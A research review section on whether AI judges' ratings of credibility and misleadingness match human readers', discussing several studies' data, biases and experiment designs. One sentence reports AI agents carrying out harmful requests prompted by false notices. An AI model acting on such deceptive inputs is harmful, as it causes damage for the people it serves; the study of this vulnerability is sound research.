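An AI judge's ratings might come closer to readers' if the prompt asks explicitly about readers. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini, which rated AI-written news items on how credible they would feel to an average reader and whether people would share them. The researchers kept the items rated both credible and likely to spread. Two people who didn't know the model's ratings then scored 120 accepted and 60 rejected items from 1 to 5 on how trustworthy they would feel to an average reader.

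The accepted items averaged 3.24 and the rejected ones 2.95, a difference of 0.287 points. That comparison is a slightly unfair test of the judge, because it rejected most items after predicting that they wouldn't spread. But its credibility scores also correlated with people's average ratings at only 0.22. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.44, which puts the reliability of their average at about 0.61 and the noise ceiling at 0.78. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation only to about 0.28.

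These two people were also guessing how others would react, so the study compares one forecast with another. And the items were rarely false. When the researchers checked 150 accepted ones, they classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading, so someone who trusts a typical item in this set has made no mistake. Kanaan and colleagues say they used the judge to assemble a collection of texts, not to measure deceptiveness.

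Biases that an AI judge shares with people can make the judge look better than it is. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and AI judges trusted the same information more when it was labelled as written by a human rather than by AI. If half the messages in a test carried each label, this bias would raise the correlation between the judges' ratings and people's, even if neither group's ratings depended on the content.

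The judge should see the same labels as the readers, or none if the experiment showed none, because a label is part of a message's effect on readers, just as a source's reputation is. Sun and colleagues found that the bias runs in the same direction for people and models, but a judge's bias could still be larger than readers'. They measured trust, so the effect of a label on what readers believe about the drug remains a separate question.

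The simulated listeners of Abdulhai and colleagues also belong with these studies, because the human data were ratings of how deceptive the conversations were.

### Labels from experts and annotators

For *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 that contained charts. Half of the charts had already been labelled misleading, for design errors such as truncated axes or reasoning errors such as cherry-picking. In the condition where the models received no hint that anything might be wrong, they distinguished the misleading charts from the others only weakly, and most flagged too many. Their explanations were also much the same for both kinds of chart, so a model may give a plausible account of why a chart misleads even when the chart is sound.

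The 16 models included GPT-5.4, so the use of old models can't fully explain the results. But the labels show whether a chart contains an error, not how many people it misled. The effect of a truncated axis, for instance, seems to depend on the question readers have to answer. The models may therefore have been right about readers in some cases that were scored as mistakes, and some of the charts they correctly flagged may have misled nobody. Blasilli and Angelini also recruited 11 visualisation experts, but asked them about the charts' rhetoric and the authors' likely intentions rather than what the experts themselves believed about the data.

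Yi's RCMN dataset comes closer in its choice of question, because each entry records what a message encourages readers to conclude and what the evidence warrants. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, received only the claim and some context. They could often identify the conclusion readers were likely to draw, but they were much worse at identifying how the message misled, especially when information was missing or misplaced. This is unsurprising, since a model can't notice an omission without knowing what was left out. A typical case would be "halves the risk of stroke", which omits the baseline risk.

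The success with readers' conclusions is less impressive than it sounds, because a language model proposed the dataset's labels and people then checked them. A person checking a plausible label may well accept it without thinking of the different conclusion an ordinary reader would draw. The five models that agree with these labels may therefore mostly be agreeing with the model that proposed them.

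RCMN also contains very few ordinary messages. Yi took the claims from a database of fact-checks, and fact-checkers rarely investigate claims that nobody suspects. Only 63 of the 2,216 messages are labelled "not misleading", so a judge that called everything misleading would be right 97% of the time. Even a more careful evaluation could only roughly estimate a judge's false-alarm rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 20% of those 63 messages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 30%.

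The dataset in Rony's dissertation is better balanced but has only 60 headlines. Three annotators compared each headline with its article. All three judged 18 headlines misleading and 23 not misleading, and they disagreed about the other 19. GPT-4 matched the human labels 88% of the time, Gemini 1.0 67% and GPT-3.5 48%. GPT-3.5 identified every misleading headline because it labelled almost all the headlines misleading.

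It isn't entirely clear which labels the models were scored against. Rony writes that a headline counted as misleading if at least one annotator said so, which would make 37 misleading and 23 not. But the published accuracy figures only fit a split of 26 misleading and 34 not, which is almost what a majority vote would give. Only one of the three annotators called ten of the headlines misleading. GPT-4 would look less accurate if those ten counted as misleading, because it rarely flagged a headline that most annotators considered not misleading.

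One headline said that pandemic deaths among pregnant Americans were "surging". All three annotators called it misleading, and the recorded explanation is that the article reported a rise in deaths without showing how many COVID had caused. GPT-4 disagreed because the article did mention an increase. Gemini agreed with the annotators, but its reason was that the headline didn't explain the surge, for example by mentioning the Delta variant. Scoring only the labels would count Gemini's answer as fully correct even though it gave a different reason.

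Six journalists then rated the explanations that GPT-4 and Gemini gave for 15 of the headlines. Rony found that the models' reasoning matched people's well when the annotators had been unanimous, but that the models' explanations of disputed headlines often didn't acknowledge other possible readings. A measured effect on readers would be most useful for these disputed headlines.

### Why judges and readers differ

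Several of these studies suggest that AI judges are too harsh, but others found the opposite.

| AI judge | Compared with | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight judges (Xu and colleagues) | Readers' ratings | Harsher than readers |
| Two AI panels (*From Repetition to Recognition*) | Two annotators | Saw too many disinformation narratives |
| GPT-4o mini (Loru and colleagues) | Ratings of news outlets | Flagged 32% of reliable outlets |
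| GPT-3.5 (Rony) | Annotators' labels | Flagged 91% of acceptable headlines |
| GPT-4 (Rony) | Annotators' labels | Missed 23% of misleading headlines |
| Gemini 1.0 (Rony) | Annotators' labels | Missed 50% of misleading headlines |
| Judge of stored notes (*FACTWASH*) | One labeller | Missed 14 of 20 misleading notes |

The judges in the last three rows had a source text to compare with the message, and at least some of their misses came from checking whether the message was accurate. The harsher judges were mostly looking for signs of disinformation or unreliability. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it had the article too, so the model matters as well as the task. Fitting can correct a judge that is uniformly harsh, but no adjustment to the scale will fix the weak rankings that Xu and Kanaan and their colleagues found.

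The differences may arise because models have more background knowledge than readers. A model that recognises a disreputable outlet or a debunked claim will judge an article misleading even if it seems fine to a reader who has never heard of either. The results with only web addresses support this explanation, but it can't account for why spin swayed models more than clinicians. Many of those models could identify the spin when asked, so a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it to answer a particular question.

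Another explanation is that models and people weigh the features of a text differently, as Xu and colleagues found for logic and emotion. A judge that disagrees with readers isn't necessarily wrong, even though it is supposed to predict them, because their credibility ratings don't measure how far they were misled. In Rony's experiment on readers, removing emotional language was the most helpful correction. If emotional language misleads people without making a text less credible to them, a judge that penalises it could predict their errors better than it predicts their ratings. Testing this would require data on what readers came to believe from the same articles.

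The third possibility is that the judge and the readers answered different questions. Someone asked "Is this disinformation?" judges the text, while someone asked "Do you believe this?" reports their own reaction. Wording matters, since in Yun and colleagues' study, asking the models about spin first removed two-thirds of the spin's effect on them. Similarly, Kanaan and colleagues gave AI agents false notices and asked them to act. Agents that first had to rate a notice's credibility carried out the harmful request 15 percentage points less often on average. Yet large differences remained in two comparisons where the questions did match. The models and clinicians answered identical questions about cancer treatments, and GPT-4o-mini and its two human raters all judged how an average reader would feel.

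An experiment could separate these explanations by using messages that already have misleadingness scores. The researcher would ask each judge for either a rating or a forecast of readers' answers, and would include the evidence in half of the prompts. If the judge's errors shrink when the evidence is missing, it was probably relying on knowledge that readers lacked. If they shrink when it makes a forecast, asking for a rating caused the errors. To test the explanation about weights, the researcher would add measures of emotional intensity and logical rigour to the fitted equation and check whether they predict the remaining errors on new messages. More than one explanation may be true, and the mixture may differ between headlines and charts.

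### Data for fitting a judge to beliefs

None of the studies described here fits an AI judge to measured changes in belief for individual messages. Allen, Watts and Rand came closest with their vaccine headlines, but they fitted their predictions to people's intentions to get vaccinated. SPIIN measured something close to belief, but had too few readers per abstract. Rony ran an experiment on readers and also tested models, but compared the models only with annotators' labels. His experiment used nine pairs of headlines, which would be too few to fit a judge.

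The chart experiment by Rho and colleagues is a more promising starting point. In it, 68 students saw both charts in each of 56 pairs, one distorted and one plain. Each pair's score would be the share of students who were wrong about the distorted chart minus the share who were wrong about the plain one. If the two sets of answers were independent, the score's standard error would be at most about 9 percentage points. The effects of the different distortions had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so the reliability of the scores would be about 0.84 and the noise ceiling about 0.91. That is comparable to the earlier example with 100 readers per group.

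Tonglet and colleagues ran 19 models on CHARTOM's 56 pairs, which appear to be the same charts, but they compared average accuracies and asked the models to answer the questions themselves. A researcher could instead ask a current model what share of students would get each chart wrong, fit its forecasts to the students' scores for some types of distortion, and test them on the rest. This would take little work, since the students have already answered. But the fitted judge would predict the errors of hurried students who see dozens of misleading charts in one session. It would also be fitted without any data on wording, so it would need new reader data before anyone used it on claims such as "halves the risk of stroke".
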